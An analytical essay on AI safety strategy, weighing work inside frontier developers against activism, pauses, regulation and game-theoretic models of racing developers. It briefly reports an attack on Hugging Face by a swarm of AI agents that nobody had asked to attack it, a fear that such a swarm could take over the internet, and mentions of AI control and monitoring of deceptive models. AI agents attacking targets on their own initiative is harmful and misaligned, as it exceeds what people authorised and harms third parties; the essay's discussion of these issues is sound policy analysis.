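The simplest argument for joining a frontier developer is access. Dangerous behaviour is likely to appear first in the most capable models, and a developer's staff can study and retrain those models before anyone else sees them, so a safety researcher will learn the most and have the most influence by joining. Nicholas Carlini, in *Career update*, says he considered starting a security nonprofit or becoming a professor, but chose Anthropic mainly because he expected to have the most impact in the near term at a company that trains large models. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes taking a job there in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude, work that nobody outside the company could do.

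Working inside may also change decisions with little effort. Many safeguards require little from a developer, and managers may neglect them only because nobody has worked out the details. A colleague who knows the details can persuade managers in a meeting, while a law takes years. Shlegeris reasons similarly about his own work, although he does it from outside. When a reader asked for examples of success, he pointed to companies' research on AI control, which tries to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it has bad goals. Another reader replied that big changes within companies depend much more on coalitions than on technical knowledge. Technical knowledge might therefore help an employee win arguments about monitoring but not about whether to train the next model.

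Employers also influence which research gets done. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay against taking such jobs, argues that every frontier developer is aiming for superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, and that research which does not support this aim rarely survives. It also argues that there is no developer that could notice its safety efforts were failing and would then stop until it understood more. Anthropic has at least slowed down a little. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) reports that the company recently delayed its next frontier training run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Shaya Zarkesh led an internal research infrastructure team there until he resigned in the summer of 2026.

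Embedded evaluators offer a way to test how strong the argument from access is. If METR's team at Anthropic can find problems as serious as those staff find, safety researchers need access but not necessarily a job at the developer. Work like Carlsmith's, which changes the model, would still require more than an evaluator's access.

Critics add that safety staff may help the company more than they restrain it. A model that follows instructions reliably is a better product, as OpenAI showed by training models on human feedback, and a respected safety team reassures customers, recruits and lawmakers. The team may speed up the development it fears and make that development look responsible. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a review for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Koehler (2023) concluded that the vast majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up AI, including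 jobs outside research and engineering.

The usual reply is that one alignment researcher adds very little to the speed of a company with thousands of staff, but a lot to a field with few experts. That may well be true of someone who works on detecting deception, but it is much less convincing for someone who makes training faster. 80,000 Hours still calls these jobs an important option to consider, while warning that their impact is hard to assess. Evidence from companies that lose their safety teams would help. If such a company releases products just as quickly and keeps its customers, the team probably did little to speed it up or make it respectable.

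### The race to the top

Amodei's main argument for having a company like Anthropic at the frontier is that a careful developer can improve the others, which he calls a "race to the top". In November 2026 he explained how he thinks this works. A developer adopts a responsible practice that attracts good candidates, and the companies they turned down then copy it so that they lose fewer people. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which practice made the difference. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also use the safety methods that the developer publishes, and its analyses of the risks help the public oversee the industry.

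He adds that the theory does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he admits a tension, because a company in the lead can pull the others upward more strongly and also accelerates the field.

Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade. He argues that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, every company could meet Anthropic's standard and still cause a disaster, and the race would bring it sooner. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company in second place can still push others to improve, though less powerfully. A smaller worry is that recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a safety practice for that reason, and so mislead the rival about what candidates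 care about.

Anthropic has not been consistent about second place. After the White House accord it said that "you can't do safety from second place". The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included this remark in a list of nine criticisms of the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents the list alongside Amodei's reply. Calvin also criticised Anthropic for making deals for $500 billion of computing power, and for abandoning its promise to slow down or stop, alone if necessary, when it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei answered with his own list of choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled some of the things Calvin listed better, including the remark about second place, but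 he defended changing the promise because he thought Anthropic needed the flexibility.

Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifices for safety, but weaker evidence for the race to the top, which also requires rivals to follow. Embedded evaluators are a better test. OpenAI followed Anthropic's example, though less fully than Altman had promised, so the theory partly worked. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly critical analysis, also grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But a company that copied Anthropic's promise to halt has less reason to keep it now that Anthropic has dropped its own.

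Judging the theory as a whole requires knowing how many costly practices rivals have adopted because of Anthropic, and how much faster they have developed AI because they were competing with it. Both are hard to measure, especially the effect on speed.

### Whether good intentions survive competition

People who favour outside limits doubt that a careful developer can stay careful. Frontier models cost billions to train. Investors and suppliers of computing power expect a return, and a company that gives up too much speed may lose their money and then its place at the frontier. On this view good intentions last until they become expensive, so only rules that bind every company at once will do. (Economists and game theorists have built models of this race, which make the incentives more precise.)

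In Zarkesh's account from inside Anthropic, the company was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to believe that pushing towards recursive self-improvement was desirable. He thinks the trouble is the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. Anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, and can use it to justify one compromise after another. Zarkesh does not blame greed, since he believes that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

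Anthropic's recent sacrifices count against the bleakest version of this argument, and Zarkesh gives the company a great deal of credit for them. But the sacrifices have been fairly small. Lifland estimates that delaying a training run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. A developer that knowingly let a rival overtake it for safety, and did not soon change its mind, would be much stronger evidence that competition does not always win.

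### If careful people leave

Many people at AI companies say that somebody will build superintelligence whether or not they take part. They argue that careful people should stay, because less careful ones would otherwise build much the same systems. Alexander made a similar argument in 2022 against shaming the more cautious companies.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (2026), a longtime MIRI researcher, responds to an argument he hears from company leaders, that they cannot stop the race to superintelligence but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares does not claim to know the right thing to do in such dire circumstances. But he argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change those circumstances. The most basic part of this is stating the danger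 plainly, and he complains that Amodei does not do it. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September 2026 whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject.

Eleven days after Soares wrote this, Amodei published five principles for legislation that would let the government block Anthropic's own models. This is a serious attempt to change the circumstances, although Soares would presumably want Amodei to ask for a halt.

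The argument also depends on what the careful developer would do with its lead. According to CA23, Anthropic's real plan is to race to build the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research before going further. CA23 predicts that this lead will be less than a month if current trends continue. If so, Anthropic's presence at the frontier would add very little time for that research, and the case for it would have to rest on the company's better safety practices or its political influence.

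How much worse the replacement would be also matters. CA23 says Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday use. But Amodei acknowledged in September that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The difference between the companies seems real but not enormous.

Zarkesh worries that people who rely on this argument have a reason to exaggerate the difference, because the more charitably Anthropic's staff think of OpenAI, the harder it is for them to justify their own part in the race. He believes Anthropic's distrust of its competitors and of China has hampered cooperation, which would be a better way to make everyone careful. He was encouraged when OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses without assurance that its rivals would do the same. Companies usually closely guard these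 measures of how well a model predicts text.

### Whose judgement suffers

Shlegeris argues that working as a moderate improves the quality of a person's beliefs, because people think more carefully when they have to persuade a well-informed audience. Moderates talk mostly to company staff who know the subject and notice mistakes, while radicals have to catch the attention of politicians and a public who mostly know little about AI. He concludes that moderates get better feedback, and says that activists he knows often become sloppy and repeat slogans. He adds that this does not make the moderates right about strategy.

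Several readers replied that moderates get better feedback because they ask easier and less important questions. It is easier to find out whether a company would adopt some cheap safeguard than how the world might stop a race to superintelligence. One reader said that nearly all the advantages Shlegeris listed would apply even more strongly to a physicist. He compared the argument to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Another pointed out that moderates get their feedback from people at AI companies, who have their own view of reality.

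Shlegeris seems right about technical matters, such as whether a monitoring system would catch a deceptive model. Company staff have no comparable expertise on whether their company should exist. If both groups wrote down predictions about AI and its politics in advance, others could check who was right more often and on which subjects. Yudkowsky's complaint about the forecasts of AGI around 2050 is a comparison of this kind that favours the radicals, but he chose the example in hindsight.

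The opposite argument is that moderates who work inside companies lose their judgement. They depend on the company for a salary, often own its shares and make friends there. People find it painful to conclude that their friends and their own work are making the world worse, so they tend not to. Zarkesh says he did not fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning until he had left Anthropic, even though he already had doubts. A former Google employee wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he became much more positive about advertising after joining Google, and gradually became cynical again after leaving.

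These stories are believable, but they do not show which of a person's opinions was the biased one. Zarkesh spent the three months after his resignation talking to people in AI safety, journalists and employees of other developers, who could also have influenced him. Activists' salaries and friends could bias them too, and their supporters may reward them for sounding alarmed. We would learn more by asking people the same questions before, during and after a job at an AI company, but this would be slow because, as Zarkesh notes, few people leave Anthropic.

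Owning shares in an AI company can affect how persuasive a person is as well as what they think. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader suggested that an employee who owns shares might be more persuasive when asking colleagues to give up money for safety, because the employee would be making the same sacrifice. The reader thought it was better to have no visible conflict of interest when talking to outsiders, since people already suspect that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

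### The funders' ties to Anthropic

Critics make the same complaint about AI safety funding. Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, has had close financial and personal ties to Anthropic, and organisations seeking grants can see this. The critics conclude that groups that might oppose Anthropic either find it harder to get money or keep quiet.

Besides Moskovitz's investment and the seat on Anthropic's board, there was a connection by marriage. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, was married to the president of a major AI company. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was leaving because he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end the confusion about his role in it, especially given his marriage. Carlsmith moved directly from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. He said his account of the move represented only his own views,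 but he showed it to the communications staff of both organizations before publishing it.

These ties are a good reason for suspicion, but they do not show that anybody lost a grant because of them. Some of the funder's harshest critics give other reasons for its refusals, saying that it feared controversy in general and that Moskovitz, who supports the Democratic Party, did not want to fund anything that looked right-wing. One of them thought the funder had stopped worrying about criticism of OpenAI after the fight over Altman's dismissal in 2023, but that criticism of Anthropic was still slightly risky. That could be checked by using the grant records to compare applicants who had criticised Anthropic with similar applicants who had criticised OpenAI. Without such a comparison, the charge rests mostly on the impressions of people who know the funder or have sought money from it.

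### Companies and the rules meant for them

Another argument for keeping a distance is that companies will write their own rules if they can. Lawmakers need technical advice, but the companies employ most of the experts and benefit from rules that are weak or that favor them over their competitors. So the people who write the rules should not depend on the companies.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that even good safety research can help companies in this way. They cite Amodei, who said in response to SB 1047 in 2024 that the science of evaluating models was so new that legislators should not be too prescriptive too early. OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 to concentrate on developing such evaluations. The research makes companies look like the natural authorities on safety and draws attention towards voluntary if-then promises. Yew and Judge do not claim that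 the evaluations are useless. On their argument, a safety researcher could do excellent work on them and still help to delay a law.

A more direct example came in October 2026, when someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would have overridden a significant part of state law, and Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal lobbying, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some of its ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept. About six weeks later, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in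 most areas.

Companies know things that lawmakers need to know, and a bill may be more likely to pass if a leading developer supports it. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. The best way to test whether a company is helping or weakening a law is to compare what it says in public with the wording it asks for in private. The leak made this comparison possible for once, and the result reflected badly on Anthropic.

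### The charge of concealed views

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, accuse people playing the inside game of hiding what they believe. Leahy and Alfour had talked to many people in AI safety, business and politics who privately thought it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped. These people considered a halt infeasible and feared that if they asked for one, nobody would listen to their more modest proposals. So they praised the modest proposals in public and kept quiet about wanting a halt.

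Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the intention. They also say it does practical harm. When they asked politicians and investors to support a halt, they often heard that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. Each person who kept quiet, they argue, made it harder for the next to speak. They gave the example of company safety policies, which they thought many supporters privately considered a poor substitute for stopping.

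According to the most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as they do not deny preferring $20. This answers the accusation of lying but not the practical complaint, because a politician who hears only about $15 will still conclude that hardly anybody wants $20.

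Another reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on company safety teams believed that all progress should stop. Perhaps they stayed quiet because they disagreed. In that case the accusation, which is hard to disprove, would treat honest disagreement as secret dishonesty.

There is better evidence about some company leaders. A third reader, who did not fully share Leahy and Alfour's position, recalled Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. A senator quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Another witness pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The reader also noted that Amodei had suggested on a podcast that the chance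 of disaster was between 10% and 25%, but did not include this in his own Senate testimony.

An anonymous survey could show how many people in the field want a halt but do not say so. That number has probably changed since 2023, because many company employees have now signed "Pacing the Frontier".

### What the extra time would be for

Some disputes are only about a pause. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to make a pause worthwhile, and says the question then was always what anyone would do with the extra time. He compares studying those models for signs of later dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have more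 time to decide how it wants to use AI.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind in 2026. The first is that, since about the summer, AI models have contributed so much to building their successors that progress has sped up drastically. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents. It did little damage, but nobody had asked the agents to attack that target, and Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

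In 2023, Elmore had already argued against waiting for better models. She did not see how anyone could know where the dangerous point was. She thought a pause that began just before superintelligence would be very fragile, because a single violation could be enough to reach it. Campaigners also could not expect to time a pause precisely, since winning support for one would take an unknown amount of time. The events of 2026 partly support both positions. Researchers have learned a lot from models that did not exist in 2023, but governments had still not adopted a slowdown when progress accelerated.

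Amodei's proposals may also provide much less time than the year or two he says would be useful. Lifland estimates that the waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, and Amodei also wants other limits. But Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence.

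Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei wants to slow down, but Häggström says the only safe choice is to stop. The comparison assumes that the driver learns nothing about the road by driving slowly, whereas Amodei thinks researchers can anticipate some of what is coming. It would help to know how often safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next. A modest slowdown could achieve a lot if they usually do, but if they usually fail, the extra months would mostly produce false confidence.

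### China, and progress that arrives all at once

The most common objection to a pause is that China would not join it. If only American companies stopped, Chinese companies would catch up and perhaps overtake them, and an authoritarian government might be the first to control superintelligence. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten described a surgical version of a pause, in which the United States should stop for very slightly less than two years if China is two years behind. But nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, and a government that overestimates it will stop for too long.

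Mowshowitz believes the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and agrees with Amodei that the United States can slow China down in other ways, such as restricting chip exports. Lifland wants a deal with China because he considers many years of slowdown necessary, which is more than these measures and the lead would allow. Zarkesh adds that the race itself has been helping China. He thinks Anthropic accelerated Chinese development through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one.

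A pause of a few months therefore depends mainly on the size of the lead, and a pause of several years depends on whether China's government would accept a deal and keep to it. Assuming that it wouldn't does not answer that question. The United States and China took a small step in September 2026, when the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

A second objection is that AI capabilities would jump when a pause ended instead of increasing gradually. Engineers would keep making faster chips during the pause, and companies would rush to train larger models on them afterward. People in the field call the unused computing capacity a compute overhang. A gradual increase seems safer because researchers can find and fix problems in each model before the next one arrives.

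Better algorithms would make the jump larger. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year. If this continued during a two-year halt in training, one chip could do the work of about nine by the end. Algorithms might improve more slowly if nobody could test them on the largest models, though Alexander expected this effect to be very slight.

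Elmore conceded that an overhang could in theory make a pause too dangerous. She answered that governments could let the computing power used for training rise on a fixed schedule, or control chip production more tightly. MIRI's draft treaty goes further and bans research that would improve the algorithms. The overhang objection is therefore strong against a short pause that ends suddenly with nothing else in place, which is roughly what the 2023 open letter requested. It is much weaker against a pause followed by a slow, controlled restart, provided governments can resist pressure to lift the limits quickly.

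### Checking a halt and ending it

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, expected people to evade one. Illegal labs would rent computers in countries that had not joined, and the researchers who cared least about safety would work for companies there. Legal developers would find loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for example by using fewer parameters more efficiently. Enforcement would get harder every year as chips became cheaper and smaller.

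Manheim replied that treaties often do some good without working perfectly. Several countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts, but fewer than would have done so otherwise, and he considered the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning successful. Supporters of a halt also point out that training a frontier model requires huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. This argument is strong as long as training requires those chips, and Alexander thought that a complete stop might provide a few decades before people could train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

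Ending a halt might be as hard as enforcing it. Belrose predicted that the debate over when to lift it would become part of the culture war and have almost nothing to do with the state of safety research. Matthew Barnett, another participant, feared that a temporary pause would never end, and cited temporary bans that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. He thought an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing the overhang, or require more and more pressure to maintain. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but had a related worry that without AI, civilisation had a better than even chance of ending or badly decaying within a hundred years. He still supported short, carefully designed pauses.

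PauseAI and MIRI would both end a halt when developers could show that it was safe to continue. But Westover's objection to safety cases applies here too. If nobody currently knows how to make a convincing argument that a powerful model is safe, then nobody knows what evidence would justify ending the halt. This may be a reason to keep the halt, since nobody can safely build the model either. But campaigners who call the halt temporary are assuming that researchers will make progress on this problem, much of it without more capable models to study.

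### Mass advocacy, and whether a movement needs both strategies

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, worried that a mass campaign would drive competent researchers away from AI safety. He described two possible futures. In one, people in the field know more about the latest models than anyone else, and the best young researchers join because the discussions are interesting. When the public demands regulation, plenty of sensible experts can help. In the other, AI safety resembles the environmental movement. It has many more supporters, but machine learning researchers feel unwelcome, and activists oppose useful alignment research because it makes AI companies look better, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. The resulting regulations are full of gaps. Ngo said this had already begun, and that someone in the field had called one of Ngo's friends "worse than Hitler".

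One reader replied that the outcomes of the two stories could be reversed. The expert community might make slow progress on a few technical problems while drawing more talented people into building AI. The mass movement might win national laws and international cooperation, as environmentalists had helped to move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean energy. Ngo answered that money speeds up renewable energy much more easily than alignment research, where it is hard even to measure progress. He supported some public advocacy for strong rules but wanted people to think about its effect on the culture of the field.

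His prediction was about researchers, so it should be possible to check whether activists have put them off AI safety. The petition for pacing suggests that three years of campaigning had not made a slowdown a taboo subject among company staff. But it can't show whether activists deterred people who never entered the field.

Elmore argues that a movement needs both strategies, because companies have little reason to accept voluntary reforms that cost them money unless refusing would be worse. Protests and public anger make refusing worse, and the inside game supplies people who can work out what the reforms should be. In her example from animal advocacy, the Good Food Institute celebrated an investment by Tyson Foods, a large meat producer, in a company developing meat without slaughter, while another group, the Humane League, was attacking Tyson on social media. She thinks that with similar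 pressure on AI developers, outside testers would no longer have to fear losing access to the models if they displeased a company.

The same pressure could backfire. Elmore's own nightmare was that Donald Trump would say he wanted to pause AI and his opponents would reject the idea because it was his. Companies might also stop talking to moderates whom they associate with the protesters. The two groups' goals are not always compatible either, since some protesters believe the safety staff are part of what they are protesting against.

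Shlegeris nonetheless says he is excited about many radical projects, has close friends who work on them and can imagine joining them himself. He works as a moderate mostly because he is better at it. This division of labour can succeed only if companies under attack from radicals remain willing to listen to moderates. Experiments on other protest movements have tested whether radical demands help or hurt moderates.

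## Models of racing and of slowing down

Whether a careful developer can stay careful depends on what it would gain by racing and what it would lose by slowing down alone. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are invented and stand for everything a developer cares about, such as profit, influence and its own survival. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

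| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists say racing dominates. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get by both slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios saw it behind "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure".

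A regulator can change the result by penalizing racing. With a penalty of 2, a developer that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, and when both race, each gets −1 instead of 1. Slowing down is then better whether the other developer slows down (3 against 2) or races (0 against −1). Any penalty above 1 is enough if the regulator always catches developers that race. If it catches only half of them, the penalty has to be above 2.

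A good reputation can have the same effect. Suppose that slowing down attracts staff and customers worth more than 1 to the developer. It then gets more than 4 if its rival also slows and more than 1 if its rival races, so slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even without a regulator. This is known as a race to the top. Someone who expects a race to the top and someone who wants binding rules could agree on every number in the table and disagree only about the size of the reward.

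The source of the reward matters too. If the careful developer wins recruits from its rival, the rival loses what the careful one gains, and a reward above 1 is still enough. If the reward instead comes from somewhere else, such as favourable press coverage, and disappears once both companies are equally careful, a developer with a careful rival would get 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. It would therefore race, and only one developer would end up careful.

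Developers also need a larger reward for a larger sacrifice. OpenAI's partial adoption of embedded evaluators is some evidence that a better reputation can be enough reward for practices that require little sacrifice, but not that it could be enough for giving up the lead.

### Repeated choices and the cost of slowing alone

Developers make this choice repeatedly, which gives them another way to avoid racing. Suppose each slows down as long as the other does, but races forever once the other has raced. With the payoffs above, slowing is better for both if the chance of a further round is always more than one in three. Lifland and colleagues similarly wrote that risk assessments trusted by every company could let rivals de-escalate in small steps, but they called this very fragile because a single frontier company could restart the race.

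It also fails if one round decides everything, because a developer that expects to reach superintelligence first has no reason to fear what its rivals will do afterwards. Companies also need to see what their rivals are doing in order to respond to it. Larsen and Dean argue that audited figures for computing power would let competitors believe a company that says it is pacing, and that this could enable a race to the top.

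The payoff of 0 for slowing alone is open to dispute, especially when the players are countries. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that pacing may therefore slow the country little or not at all overall. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead in capabilities at about four to eight months. They think China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. If the payoff for slowing alone were more than 1, a country would do better to slow even against a rival that kept racing.

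### How much safety a racing team gives up

Real developers can also be more or less careful, which a choice between two options leaves out. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which each team picks its own level of safety. It has these variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
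- *s* is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team does not mind who succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s*. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams.

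Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level. The simplest case is one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. They think this is close to real AI research, where teams know their resources but not how hard the problem is. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

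*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

and teams choose complete safety if μ is at least *e* × *n*. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams would choose a safety level of one half and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams would choose one fifth and face an 80% chance.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. If it were any more cautious, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to reduce its own safety and overtake. A team that leads by 0.2 has a safety level of only 0.2 at full enmity, and 0.4 at half enmity. A small lead therefore allows little safety, which is a problem for any plan to win the race and then use the lead to be careful.

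The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The percentages depend on the choice of μ, which nobody can measure, so only the direction in which they change is informative. More enmity raises the danger or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims.

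In the model, adding a team makes all the others less careful, which seems to count against founding a new company to make the race safer. The argument for Anthropic is that it cares more about safety than its rivals do, and the model can't test this because it gives every team the same values. But for Anthropic's entry to make the race safer, its greater care would have to outweigh the loss of care among the other teams.

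More surprisingly, information increases the danger in this model. A team takes more risks when it knows it is weak, and a leader does the same when it sees a rival close behind. OpenAI's publication of its perplexity losses, which Zarkesh found encouraging, could therefore increase the danger if nothing else changed. However, the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and real companies may need to share information before they can make them. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Their result is a reason to be wary of companies advertising how far ahead they are, but not a good reason to oppose audits that check whether a company is keeping a promise.

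### When penalties help and when promises do

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) asks when a regulator should step in. In its model, teams must complete a number of steps to win a large final prize. Safe teams pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams pay nothing and move at a higher speed, *s*, but with probability *p* a disaster wipes out their winnings. Teams tend to copy whichever others are doing best.

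When the prize is large and close, the outcome depends on how *p* compares with two thresholds. If everyone is unsafe, each team finishes *s* times as fast but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. Teams as a group therefore do better by being safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%:

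- Below 33%, teams cut corners and are better off for it. Penalties would only hold them back.
- Between 33% and 78%, teams would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Penalties help.
- Above 78%, the danger is enough to make teams behave safely, so penalties are unnecessary.

With more teams, the middle range extends upwards until the top range disappears, because it becomes more likely that at least one team will cut corners and win.

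These thresholds imply that a safety researcher who halves the delay caused by a safeguard would change very little, because in the model the slightest advantage in speed wins the entire prize. Even if cutting corners made a team only 1% faster, safe behaviour would not spread until the risk of disaster was above about 67%. Real AI companies share a market, and second place has been worth a great deal so far, so reducing the delay probably does more good than the model implies. It would matter less if developers came to believe that the first to reach superintelligence would take everything.

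When the prize is far away, teams care more about their income along the way, and safe behaviour spreads more easily. So does a strategy of starting out safe and then copying the rival's last move. When the prize is close, this strategy does not prevent unsafe teams from taking over, which supports the worry that companies could not restrain each other near the end of the race. Han and colleagues also find cases with a distant prize where regulators should encourage more risk.

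The model's warning against regulating low-risk races should be read with care, because its low-risk range includes chances of disaster as high as one in three. The range extends that far because an unsafe team loses only its own winnings in a disaster. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the competing teams share the damage, and the thresholds for a close prize did not change. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race. If a disaster could kill everyone, the range in which society gains from cutting corners would shrink to almost nothing, so the warning makes more sense for ordinary AI products.

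A regulator often does not know how high the risk is. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a remedy that does not require this knowledge. In their model, two teams can agree to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both sign. If a team signs and then cheats, an outside institution can slow it down as punishment, or the other team can do so but slows itself down too. A team that refuses to sign can cut corners without being punished.

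When the risk is low, teams that openly refuse to sign do best, and nobody punishes them. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful teams sign, keep their word and punish cheats. If a rival refuses to sign, they cut corners too, so the rival gains no advantage. When the risk is higher, unconditionally safe teams do best. Penalising all unsafe behaviour does worse if punishment slows the punished team a lot and the punisher only a little, because it then suppresses useful risk-taking when the danger is low. It also does worse if punishment slows both teams equally, because too many teams then stay unsafe in the middle range.

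Having an outside institution slow cheats down gives similar results. In one version, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, below a safe team's speed of 1. In another, it cuts the cheat's speed only to 1, which works less well in the middle range.

This result could easily mislead someone who reads only the title, because the agreements are voluntary to sign but binding once signed. A frontier safety policy that a company can rewrite whenever it likes is a much weaker commitment. Anthropic dropped its promise to halt, and no rival or institution slowed it down in response. A contract between developers with penalties for breaking it would fit the model better, though competition law may forbid one. The model also covers only two teams at a time. If every frontier developer had to sign before an agreement took effect, one refusal would leave all the others unbound.

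Both remedies therefore need someone who can catch and punish a developer. A general penalty also needs a regulator who knows that the risk is high enough to justify it. People who already believe frontier AI is very dangerous will think this condition is met, so for them voluntary commitments lose their main advantage.

### How much time a waiting period would buy

The race models show when developers would hold back, but not how much later dangerous AI would arrive if they did. The AI Futures Project estimates that delay with a model of takeoff, the period when AI speeds up its own development. Lifland's December 2026 estimates for Amodei's waiting periods came from this model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence.

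| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

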